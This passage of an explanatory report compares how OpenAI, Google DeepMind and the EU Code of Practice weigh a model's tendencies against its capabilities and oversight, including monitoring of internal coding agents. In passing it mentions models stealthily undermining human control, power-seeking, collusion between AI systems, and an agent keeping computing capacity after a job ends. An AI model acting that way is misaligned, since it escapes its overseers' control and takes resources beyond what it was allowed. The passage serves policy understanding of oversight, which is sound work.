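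OpenAI and Google DeepMind also combine evidence about a model's tendencies with limits on what it can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) accepts several kinds of safeguard against a misaligned model, including evidence that the model applies human values in new settings, and oversight and system design that would contain it if it did not. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) puts more weight on ability. It calls for extra precautions once a model could reason and act stealthily enough to undermine human control, whether or not anyone has found that it is inclined to. The forensics post notes that both companies, like Anthropic, have begun to monitor the coding agents they use internally.

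The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and signed by all three companies, treats a model's propensities as a source of risk, along with its capabilities and the access it has. The code's examples of these behavioral tendencies include misalignment with human intent, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. A developer could therefore report that its agent tends to keep computing capacity after a job ends, even if the developer has not yet established why.
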